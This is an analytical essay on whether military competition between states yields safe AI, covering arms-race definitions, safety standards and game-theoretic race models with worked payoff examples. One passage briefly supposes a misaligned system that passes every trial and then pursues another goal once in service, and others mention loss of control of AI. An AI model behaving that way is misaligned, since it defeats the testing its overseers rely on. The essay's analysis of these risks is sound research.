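# Do military races between states produce safe AI?

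## What military competition in AI is, and what would count as a safe outcome

States compete militarily in artificial intelligence (AI) when they try to gain an advantage over rivals by putting AI into their armed forces and intelligence services. The United States and China are the main rivals, though many other countries are working on military uses. The systems range from software that sorts satellite images to drones that pick their own targets, and some run on models that companies also sell to the public.

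A state has an interest in making its own weapons safe. A missile that turns back on the ship that fired it, or a planning program that invents enemy units, hurts the side that relies on it, and an army full of such equipment will probably lose to one whose equipment works. One can therefore argue that competition makes military AI safe, because states that field faulty systems get beaten, so those that want to survive test theirs carefully, even without goodwill or a treaty.

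But rivals also have reasons to hurry, and may skip the trials that would have exposed a fault. Some of the harm from an unsafe system also falls on others, which weakens the owner's motive to prevent it. A risk is private if the harm falls only on the state that built or used the system, and shared if it also falls on rivals and bystanders. Shared risks include accidental war, the theft and spread of a dangerous technology, and the loss of control of an AI system.

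Broadly defined, an arms race occurs when rivals build up or improve their weapons in response to each other. It often grows out of a security dilemma, in which a state's defensive steps make its rival less secure, so the rival responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this dilemma in 1978. Sarah Kreps applies it to AI in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps argues that outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily observe progress in AI, which is contained in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She argues that a state will assume the worst if it cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive.

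Making a rival less secure can be worthwhile, since it may deter an attack. But as Scharre (2021) explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the rival's response may leave both sides poorer and no more secure than before, or in a worse kind of war. Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany adopted it partly because it feared French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

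### What military AI covers

Much military AI is used for intelligence, planning and cyber operations rather than for firing weapons. Intelligence agencies use it to search images, intercepted signals and documents. Decision-support software proposes plans or targets to a commander, who then chooses. In cyber operations, AI finds flaws in code that defenders can patch or attackers can exploit. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model both to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and to test whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

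An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have had narrow versions since at least the 1980s, in air and missile defences with an automatic mode for attacks too fast for a human crew. But most of the drones flying in Ukraine at the time of the interview still had a person at the controls.

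Armed forces also buy general-purpose models for everyday work. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's Gemini on a platform for about three million staff (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). The department's AI strategy, issued the same month, covers nearly the whole range of uses, from new ways of fighting with AI to software agents for office work (Department of War 2026).

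These purchases tie military competition to the civilian race for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Private companies build these models, sell them widely and update them often, whereas only governments held the first nuclear weapons. The companies discover some of the models' capabilities only along the way, so a military that buys a model depends on how carefully or hastily the company developed it. Military competition also puts pressure on the civilian race. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for the United States to slow development, people inside and outside the Trump administration responded by asking about China, because they feared losing an American lead that they estimated at roughly six months.

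### Three standards of safety

People who call a military AI system safe may mean that it works reliably for its owner, does not harm bystanders, or does not raise the shared risk. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Reliability means that a system does what its operator intends under the conditions in which it is used. Armed forces check it through test and evaluation, the formal trials that a weapon or software system undergoes before and during use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines reliability in much the same way, along with three other properties that, like reliability, serve the system's owner. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to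 monitor and correct a system, and steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives.

Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. An aligned system can still be unreliable, such as a program that pursues only the goal its makers gave it but mistakes a bus for a tank in snow. A misaligned system might do well in every trial and then pursue some other goal once it is in service.

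Keeping bystanders safe requires more than reliability. A perfectly reliable bomb kills civilians if its operator picks the wrong building or accepts their deaths in order to hit the target. The owner's self-interest gives weaker protection here because other people suffer the harm, although law, public opinion and allies can all impose consequences on a state.

The standard of shared risk concerns a system's effects on the world at large and on relations between rivals. One danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through error or misreading though neither side chose it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites policy researcher Chris Meserole's warning that if a military AI system caused an accident and the other side mistook it for an attack, calming the situation would be exceedingly hard. Testing each system separately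 may not reveal the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that systems that did well in their own trials could still cause a catastrophe when they meet in combat.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* starts from the common belief that submarines with nuclear missiles are secure second-strike forces, meaning that they would survive a nuclear attack and could retaliate. Suppose a navy builds software that combines sonar and satellite data and finds a rival's submarines nearly every time. The software is reliable and injures no civilians, but the rival now has to fear losing its means of retaliation in a single attack, which gives it a reason to fire first in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make submarines and missiles much easier to find, and that every nuclear power would then have to assume a greater risk of losing its forces.

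I doubt that AI will ever make such a first strike dependable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that the defender can use decoys and unpredictable movements, and that the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A rival's fear of the software could raise the risk to both sides even if the software would fail in a real attack, and proof that it worked would increase that fear.

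### The dispute over the name "arms race"

Some scholars define an arms race much more narrowly than the broad definition above. Scharre relies on Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined it by "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The growth must come from the military rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the nations must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put the historical norm for growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for some kind of unusually rapid build-up.

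In 2021 Scharre found that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions about the two rivals but failed the one about spending. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of over $700 billion. Wallace's test is about growth in the budget rather than AI's share of it, but such a small share is still evidence against an arms race. For AI alone to raise the budget by 10 per cent, spending on it would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $75 billion in a year. Private investment would raise the total, but most of it does not go into weapons. Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon, and is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile.

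Four years later Scharre still held that view. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the Pentagon devoted about 1 per cent of its budget to AI and that this was "not even a priority". Scharre saw an "adoption competition" instead, a contest over which armed forces learn to use the technology well. American and Chinese laboratories were six to twelve months apart at most, while the US military lagged the frontier by five years or perhaps ten, so a small lead between laboratories meant little. Some of that lag has since closed. In August 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But reorganising a fleet around a new model is the harder part of adoption, and takes far longer than giving staff access to one.

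American officials have taken up the term themselves. The January 2026 strategy uses the phrase "In the AI arms race" in a passage about designing systems with replaceable parts. Singh (2026) observed in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memo treats the race as a settled condition without arguing that it exists. Hegseth also used the term in the speech at SpaceX, saying that America's potential adversaries were running "a wartime arms race" while the Pentagon ran a peacetime science fair.

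New budget figures have also reopened the question of military spending. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the current year's budget. The request included $54.6 billion for an office that tests drones and autonomous systems, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Growth on that scale would easily pass Wallace's threshold. But this was only a request, and most of the drone money depended on a special budget bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). By the summer, leading Republicans on the spending committees had expressed doubts about that bill, as Lackey (2026), whose company sells planning software to the military, noted in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy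 Has a Funding Problem*. The $54.6 billion also pays for drones, so it measures something different from Scharre's 1 per cent, and it is only about an eighth of the increase the Pentagon wanted.

Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on the other side. In December 2026, a Washington consultancy reported that China's annual spending on military equipment had overtaken America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That comparison covers military equipment in general, so it doesn't show how fast Chinese spending on AI is growing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, doubts that "race" is the right word, because the two countries want different things from AI.

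On the evidence so far, military AI fits the broad definition of an arms race better than Wallace's. Calling it an arms race may also affect how states behave. Scharre advised governments to avoid the term because a rival that believes it is in a race has more reason to take shortcuts in testing.

### Three positions

Scharre denies that there is an arms race but still worries about safety, so whether military competition between states produces safe AI remains an open question whether or not we call that competition a race. The answers fall into roughly three groups.

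Some argue that competition makes states more careful. Commanders want weapons they can trust and forces they can control. Equipment built to military specifications often withstands harsher conditions than its commercial equivalent, and armies accept extra weight or awkward handling to get it. This is a safety-performance trade-off, in which a state gives up speed or capability to lower the chance of disaster. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, raises the possibility that the added risks of AI could make leaders more careful about where they rely on algorithms in nuclear forces. Kreps defends moving quickly, arguing that if states moved quickly and fairly openly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, they would spend less time guessing at each other's capabilities. That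 argument is about misjudgement between governments, not about whether a given weapon works.

Others expect competition to erode safety. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees AI companies already cutting corners, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. Armed forces are used to accidents. Scharre reports that accidents outside war killed over 5,000 American service members from 2006 to 2020. He also describes how managers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The deadline came from funding and not from a foreign rival, but a rival can impose deadlines too. Competition may also speed up fighting, if each side hands more decisions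 to machines for fear that the other side's machines will react faster.

A third group thinks the result depends on conditions. Horowitz thinks the important one is how confident a nuclear state is that its forces could survive an attack and strike back. The more confident it is, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A state's position in the race may also matter. Scharre worries that China's military, being behind, would take more risks with untested systems than the state ahead, though the Chinese officers Scharre has spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to stay in charge of it. Formal models of AI races add enmity, which measures how much worse off a state is if its rival wins than if it wins itself.

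*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports the finding that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Economists call this risk compensation, in which people act more boldly because a safety improvement has made each action less dangerous. The survey also identifies closely matched competitors as a particular danger.

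## Formal models: why a competing state buys some safety but too little

### What a state loses when its own weapon fails

A weapon is worth having only if it works, so even a state that cares only about winning will work on reliability up to a point. Suppose an army has a drone that would be worth 100 if it never failed. It works half the time, so it is worth 50. Some months of trials and repairs raise the success rate to 80 per cent, but the rival improves its defences in the meantime, and a drone that never failed would now be worth only 90. The army still gains from the delay, because 80 per cent of 90 is 72. A second round of trials brings the figures to 95 per cent and 85, for a worth of about 81. A third would bring them to 96 per cent and 83, for a worth of just under 80. A selfish army therefore skips the third round and puts the drone into service.

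When a weapon is faulty, a failed mission may be the smallest of the state's losses. Faulty weapons kill the troops who carry them or stand near them. A commander who cannot recall a swarm of drones has lost control of part of the army, and the government may then be unable to keep a ceasefire it promised. After a bad accident, allies may stop hosting bases, sharing intelligence and putting their own soldiers next to the equipment. Because the state itself suffers all these losses, it has a selfish reason to pay for testing, an off switch, and software that follows orders.

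The pressure to make AI safe is probably weaker in peacetime than the arithmetic suggests, because many faults come to light only in a war, while budget deadlines come every year.

The army's calculation also leaves out the risk shared with other countries. The drone still fails one time in twenty, and the result is the same even if some of those failures hit a village across the border or a rival's radar station during a crisis.

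### Where the pressure stops

A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose two equally matched states compete for a military advantage worth 100 to the winner, and either can skip a set of tests. Skipping the tests raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, lowers its rival's by the same amount, and raises the chance of a disaster, such as an accidental war, by 5 points. Each state would lose 150 in a disaster. The table gives each state's expected gain or loss compared with a race in which both run the tests.

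| | State B tests | State B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **State A tests** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −17.5, B: +2.5 |
| **State A skips** | A: +2.5, B: −17.5 | A: −15, B: −15 |

A state that skips testing gains 10, a tenth of the prize, and loses 7.5, a twentieth of 150. So each state is 2.5 better off if it skips, whatever the other does. But if both skip, their advantages cancel and the two extra risks add up to 10 percentage points, so each ends up 15 worse off than if both had tested, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

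A state in this position voluntarily holds back only when its own loss from the disaster exceeds 200, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10. But skipping leaves the two states jointly worse off at any disaster cost above zero, because one side's extra chance of winning is the other side's lost chance. Harm to bystanders would widen the gap between each state's interest and the common interest, since neither state counts it.

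Private losses can close the gap. If the state that caused the disaster also lost ships and allies worth a further 60, its total loss would be 210 and it would run the tests for purely selfish reasons. The result also depends on the other figures. If skipping the tests raised the chance of winning by only 7 percentage points, the expected gain of 7 would be less than the expected loss of 7.5, and both states would test.

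Three researchers at RAND have built much the same trade-off into a general model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the cautious one wins with a chance of x, which is below one half. Acceleration costs both countries c. Each country accelerates, whatever the other does, if

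(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the right side, the expected cost, is 7.5, so both countries race.

The RAND model differs from the example when c is larger. In the RAND model, a single accelerating country brings on the whole shared cost. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds no danger by joining in, and it still improves its chance of winning. So if c exceeds the gain, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the example, each state's haste adds its own 5 points of risk, so a large enough loss stops each state from rushing regardless of what the other does.

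### A race with a leader and a laggard

States are rarely equal, and they have more options than testing or skipping tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that allows for both facts and became the standard model of AI races. It describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but a team can also be a state.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e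 = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, e, measures how much a government fears its rival winning relative to how much it fears a disaster. If the government came to fear a disaster more, e would fall, even if it disliked its rival as much as before.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only with a safety level below s − D. Winning in that way is worth slightly less than s − D to the laggard, since that is the chance that its hurried AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The laggard stays behind as long as

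(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. So do Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, who restate the model with the payoffs written out. (Strictly, safety levels between D and D/e can be stable too, but only if the laggard sets its own safety so low that it would be sorry to win.)

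With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. At e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. The laggard could then win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, and so is losing to a rival whose AI works 40 per cent of the time.

Even bitter enemies choose some safety in this model, because a disaster would deny the leader the prize. They still choose far too little, and the leader gains nothing from the extra danger, because it would still have the higher score and win if both sides could bind themselves to full safety. At e = 0.5, full safety would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. Closely matched competitors are more dangerous, and when neither side has a lead, safety falls to zero.

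Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when the teams know less about each other. The next table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
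| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Teams that do not know how strong they are all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety. But at an enmity of 0.5, publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own. The body of the paper acknowledges such cases, though its abstract goes a little too far by stating as a general rule that more knowledge means more danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) has since examined hidden capabilities in races for dangerous military technology. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a race in which safety knowledge grows over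 time.

Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table, partly because a leader with more rivals is more likely to have one close behind. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of competitors using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Firms put a larger share into speed when the market is more crowded. With few competitors, however, giving each of them more resources may lower the risk, because they then have enough for both. This is mildly encouraging for a contest between two rich states, although the model concerns firms.

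The danger also falls as the range of capabilities widens, because skill then matters more to who wins and cutting corners matters less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

### How unsafe play spreads

The teams in that model choose once and calculate perfectly. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the race instead lasts many rounds, and the players copy whoever is doing well, much as armed forces copy each other's methods.

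In each round a player develops its AI either safely or unsafely. Safe development slightly reduces the player's payoff and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids this reduction and, in the paper's main example, moves at speed 1.5. Every round brings a modest benefit, and the player who finishes first also wins a much larger prize. An unsafe player earns nothing in a round if somebody discovers its shortcuts. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has won, which becomes more likely as its share of unsafe rounds grows.

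Each player follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player starts safely and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to switch to the strategies that earn more.

When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends almost entirely on the speed of unsafe development and the risk of a setback. A population of safe players earns more than a population of unsafe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/speed, but imitation favours safe play only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed). The 3 arises because an unsafe player takes the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player gets half against a safe opponent and none against an unsafe one.

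At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below a setback risk of 0.33, unsafe play spreads and the players earn more from it. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that they play safe. Between the two, unsafe play spreads even though the players would all earn more if they all played safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. With five competitors instead of two, it runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player, who then wins. The conditional strategy does not help in a short race, because the opponent is already ahead by the time a conditional player retaliates. People have since played a version of this race in an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

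Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone and warn that regulation there would do harm. That advice does not carry over easily to weapons, because they measure social welfare by the racers' average earnings, which leaves out bystanders. Two competing armies might reasonably accept a one-in-four chance of a setback, even if that risk is terrible for the people who live between them.

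### How far the assumptions hold

All these models have a winner, but much military competition, including Scharre's "adoption competition", has no point at which one side wins. In the RAND formula, the prize enters only as A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second, so a state that can later copy or buy most of the benefits has little reason to hurry. If the loser in the worked example still received 40 of the 100, a state would gain only 6 by skipping tests and lose 7.5, so both states would run the tests. Latecomers can even have the advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release their AI too early in order to be first, but may also wait too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments.

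Bova and colleagues study deliberately shrinking the prize by having the winner pledge part of it to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and both sides value the causes as highly as their own winnings, the pledge has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. The leader with a lead of 0.2 would then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. They had companies in mind and admit that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, a worry that applies even more to a state.

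A longer race also favours safety. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, a setback risk of 0.6 led to unsafe play when the race was short. When it was long, the steady earnings of each round mattered more than the final prize, and the safe and conditional players came to dominate. (The model somewhat favours conditional players, since their payoffs leave out the risk of a setback once they have turned unsafe.) Abraham and colleagues find something similar when the two countries in their model choose again in every round. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development yields more in the meantime.

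Competition over software that sorts satellite images or plans supply routes looks like the long race. The more pessimistic results therefore apply most strongly to capabilities that might immediately decide a conflict, such as AGI or a reliable way to find every submarine.

The assumption that safety always slows development is also doubtful. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability one for one. A reader objected in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. The drone at the start of this section is an example, since two rounds of trials made the army stronger. A one-for-one trade-off is wrong for a weapon that does not yet work, though it may be about right for the last few precautions.

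Research on language models gives mixed evidence on whether making a model safer reduces its abilities, a loss that AI researchers call an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies in which safety training weakened a model's reasoning, along with methods that reduce the damage. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's training data and has only a marginal effect on its general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from such work that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. None of this research covers weapons trials, which take time on a test range however developers train the software.

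The trade-off may also get worse. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. If they are right, testing will take up a growing share of the time needed to field a new system, and skipping it will save more. However, Abraham and colleagues point out that an accelerated programme might cause small accidents, and that the public backlash could then stall it.

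The remaining assumption is that a disaster harms everyone equally. Bova and colleagues note that Armstrong's model depends on this, since every team gets zero when the winner's AI fails. A state will be more careful if it bears more of the loss from its own failure. Han and colleagues tried a version in which one player's setback also hurts a safe opponent, and found little difference in short races. But players in that version can lose only what they have earned, and a safe player who is losing a short race has earned very little, so it doesn't test what states would do if the disaster were a war that destroyed their cities.

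A state's incentive to hold back depends largely on whether doing so lowers the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyses a winner-takes-all race to AGI in which it does not. The state that deploys first gets the prize if its AI is safe and suffers the disaster if it is not. The state that waits gets no prize and faces the same disaster with the same probability. Because the expected harm from disaster is the same in both payoffs, a bigger disaster does not deter either side. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that in a crowded market firms will race even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit the firms that stay out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

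*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. A state that pauses can still win if it is far enough ahead, and everyone then avoids the risk. If the states fear a loss of control enough, each does better by pausing.

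Which model is closer to the truth depends on the danger. Two states with faulty missile-warning software each add to the risk of accidental war, so either can make itself safer by repairing its own, as in the worked example. A state that delays an uncontrollable AI by a few months gains much less if its rival is about to release one anyway. Tan calculates that a penalty on the state at fault, equal to twice the loss each side suffers from the disaster, would restore restraint, but no court could impose that on a great power. The nearest substitute is the damage a state suffers from its own faulty weapons, which does not necessarily increase with the harm to others.

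## Formal models: how a lead, a rival's secrets and shared danger change the result

### A race in which waiting makes a weapon safer

A state that holds back a new weapon for a year will usually come to understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect in a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can deploy a strong version, or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the weak version, which it understands poorly.

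A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster for both states or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Both states get −1 in a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

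Consider a laggard at level 1 facing a leader at level 2. Let p be the chance that the leader wins if the laggard waits, w the chance that the laggard's weak version wins, and d the chance that it causes a disaster. In a simplified version that ignores disasters caused by the leader, waiting is worth −pe to the laggard. Deploying is worth −d − (1 − w − d)pe, because a harmless failure leaves the laggard where it was. So it deploys if

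p × e × (w + d) > d.

Suppose the leader will probably win (p = 0.8), and the laggard's version has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9 the left side is 0.216, which is above 0.10, so the laggard gambles. At an enmity of 0.3 it is 0.072, so the laggard waits. If the laggard's version had only a 2 per cent chance of winning, it would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, because the left side would be 0.086, still below 0.10.

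Now suppose the laggard catches up and its chance of losing falls to one half. It can also deploy an equally powerful version more safely, with a disaster risk of, say, 1 per cent. The next table shows the results.

| Enmity | Laggard while behind | Both states once level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Deploys, with a 10% risk each time | Deploy, with a 1% risk each time |
| 0.3 | Waits | Deploy, with a 1% risk each time |
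| 0.05 | Waits | Wait until one has mastered the technology |

A close race is therefore safer between bitter enemies, because the state that is behind no longer has to take risks with AI it barely understands. It is more dangerous between moderate rivals, because a state that would otherwise stay out joins the race.

Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for the full model, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress. They multiply enmity by the chance that the weak version ends the race, in either victory or disaster. If the product is at most twice the risk that a level-2 state runs with that version, neither state takes any risk. This is the inequality above with p at one half. Above that limit a tie is more dangerous than a gap, but above a second, higher limit the gap is more dangerous. Where several outcomes are stable, they report the safest one, so real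 states could do worse.

Scharre's worry about a lagging Chinese military fits this model only if China's less advanced systems have a fair chance of success and its leaders consider an American victory nearly as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders could make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. They prefer measures that reduce enmity, which never raise the risk in their model.

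The leader may also take more risk when it faces a desperate laggard, since winning quickly ends the race before the laggard's risk-taking causes a disaster. That motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. The main results still hold in that case, because losing the race also harms a state, and states are still less careful than they would be if they could bind each other to caution.

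Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the same point with rough estimates for three AI companies. In the main scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule on research effort would cut it to 4 per cent. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the gap to the contest for commercial leadership and the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 per cent, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. Making each company take full account of the danger it creates for the others would therefore leave much of the pressure to race in place.

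### When better safety raises the risk

The same model contains a clear case of risk compensation. Suppose a state with an enmity of 0.6 can deploy either of two versions of a weapon. The cautious version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of letting the rival win. For the strong version, these chances are 40 per cent and 5 per cent. The cautious version is worth −0.05 − 0.6 × 0.50 = −0.35 to the state. The strong one is worth −0.40 − 0.6 × 0.05 = −0.43, so the state does not deploy it.

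Researchers then halve the strong version's disaster risk to 20 per cent, and each disaster they prevent becomes a victory. The strong version is now worth −0.23, so the state deploys it, and the total risk of disaster rises from 5 to 20 per cent. In general, a state chooses the strong version if

extra risk of disaster < e × reduction in the chance of losing.

In the example, the right side is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and the research reduces the left side from 0.35 to 0.15. The next table shows how the same research would affect states with other levels of enmity.

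| Enmity | Disaster risk before the research | Disaster risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% (cautious version) | 5% (cautious version) |
| 0.6 | 5% (cautious version) | 20% (strong version) |
| 0.9 | 40% (strong version) | 20% (strong version) |

Safety research helps bitter enemies, because they were already using the strong, more dangerous version. Research that reduced that version's risk below 5 per cent would leave everyone safer than at the start, whatever the enmity. Partial improvements cause harm between moderate rivals, because they lead a state to switch to the strong version. The switch raises that state's payoff from −0.35 to −0.23, but a neutral neighbour faces four times the danger and gains nothing.

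Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when both states respond to each other. In one of their cases, enmity is 0.3 and a level-2 state that uses the weaker version runs a 5 per cent risk. If the strongest available version carries a risk below about 17 per cent, both states always use it. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, there is a stable outcome in which neither state deploys anything until the laggard catches up, and then both use the weaker version.

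They suggest that researchers sometimes hold back small safety advances until the danger has fallen substantially, or make the less powerful version safer so that states prefer it. Their example is autonomous weapons, which major powers had been slow to field for fear of mistakes. A modest improvement might persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. I am cautious about this advice because it requires researchers to know how close a government is to switching to the more powerful version, and withholding a safety advance from a government that has already switched is clearly harmful.

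### What a state learns about its rival

In the races described so far, each state knows how strong the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax that assumption in *Information Hazards in AI Races*. They compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. They also vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. In Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

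More decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the values examined. One reason is that a shortcut is worth taking only if it raises the chance of winning enough. In the earlier example of two states that could skip tests, it had to add more than 7.5 percentage points, and few shortcuts add that much in a race where small advantages count for little.

Learning a rival's strength can reduce the danger or increase it. Suppose a race is equally likely to be close or lopsided. Skipping safety tests adds 14 percentage points to a state's chance of winning a close race, but only 2 in a lopsided race, because the result is nearly settled. A state that cannot tell which race it is in expects to gain 8 points, so it skips the tests. If capabilities were public, both states would skip them only in close races, and the danger would arise half as often.

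But if skipping the tests adds only 10 points in a close race, the average gain falls to 6, and states that know nothing about each other run the tests. If they published their capabilities, they would skip the tests whenever the race turned out to be close. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close.

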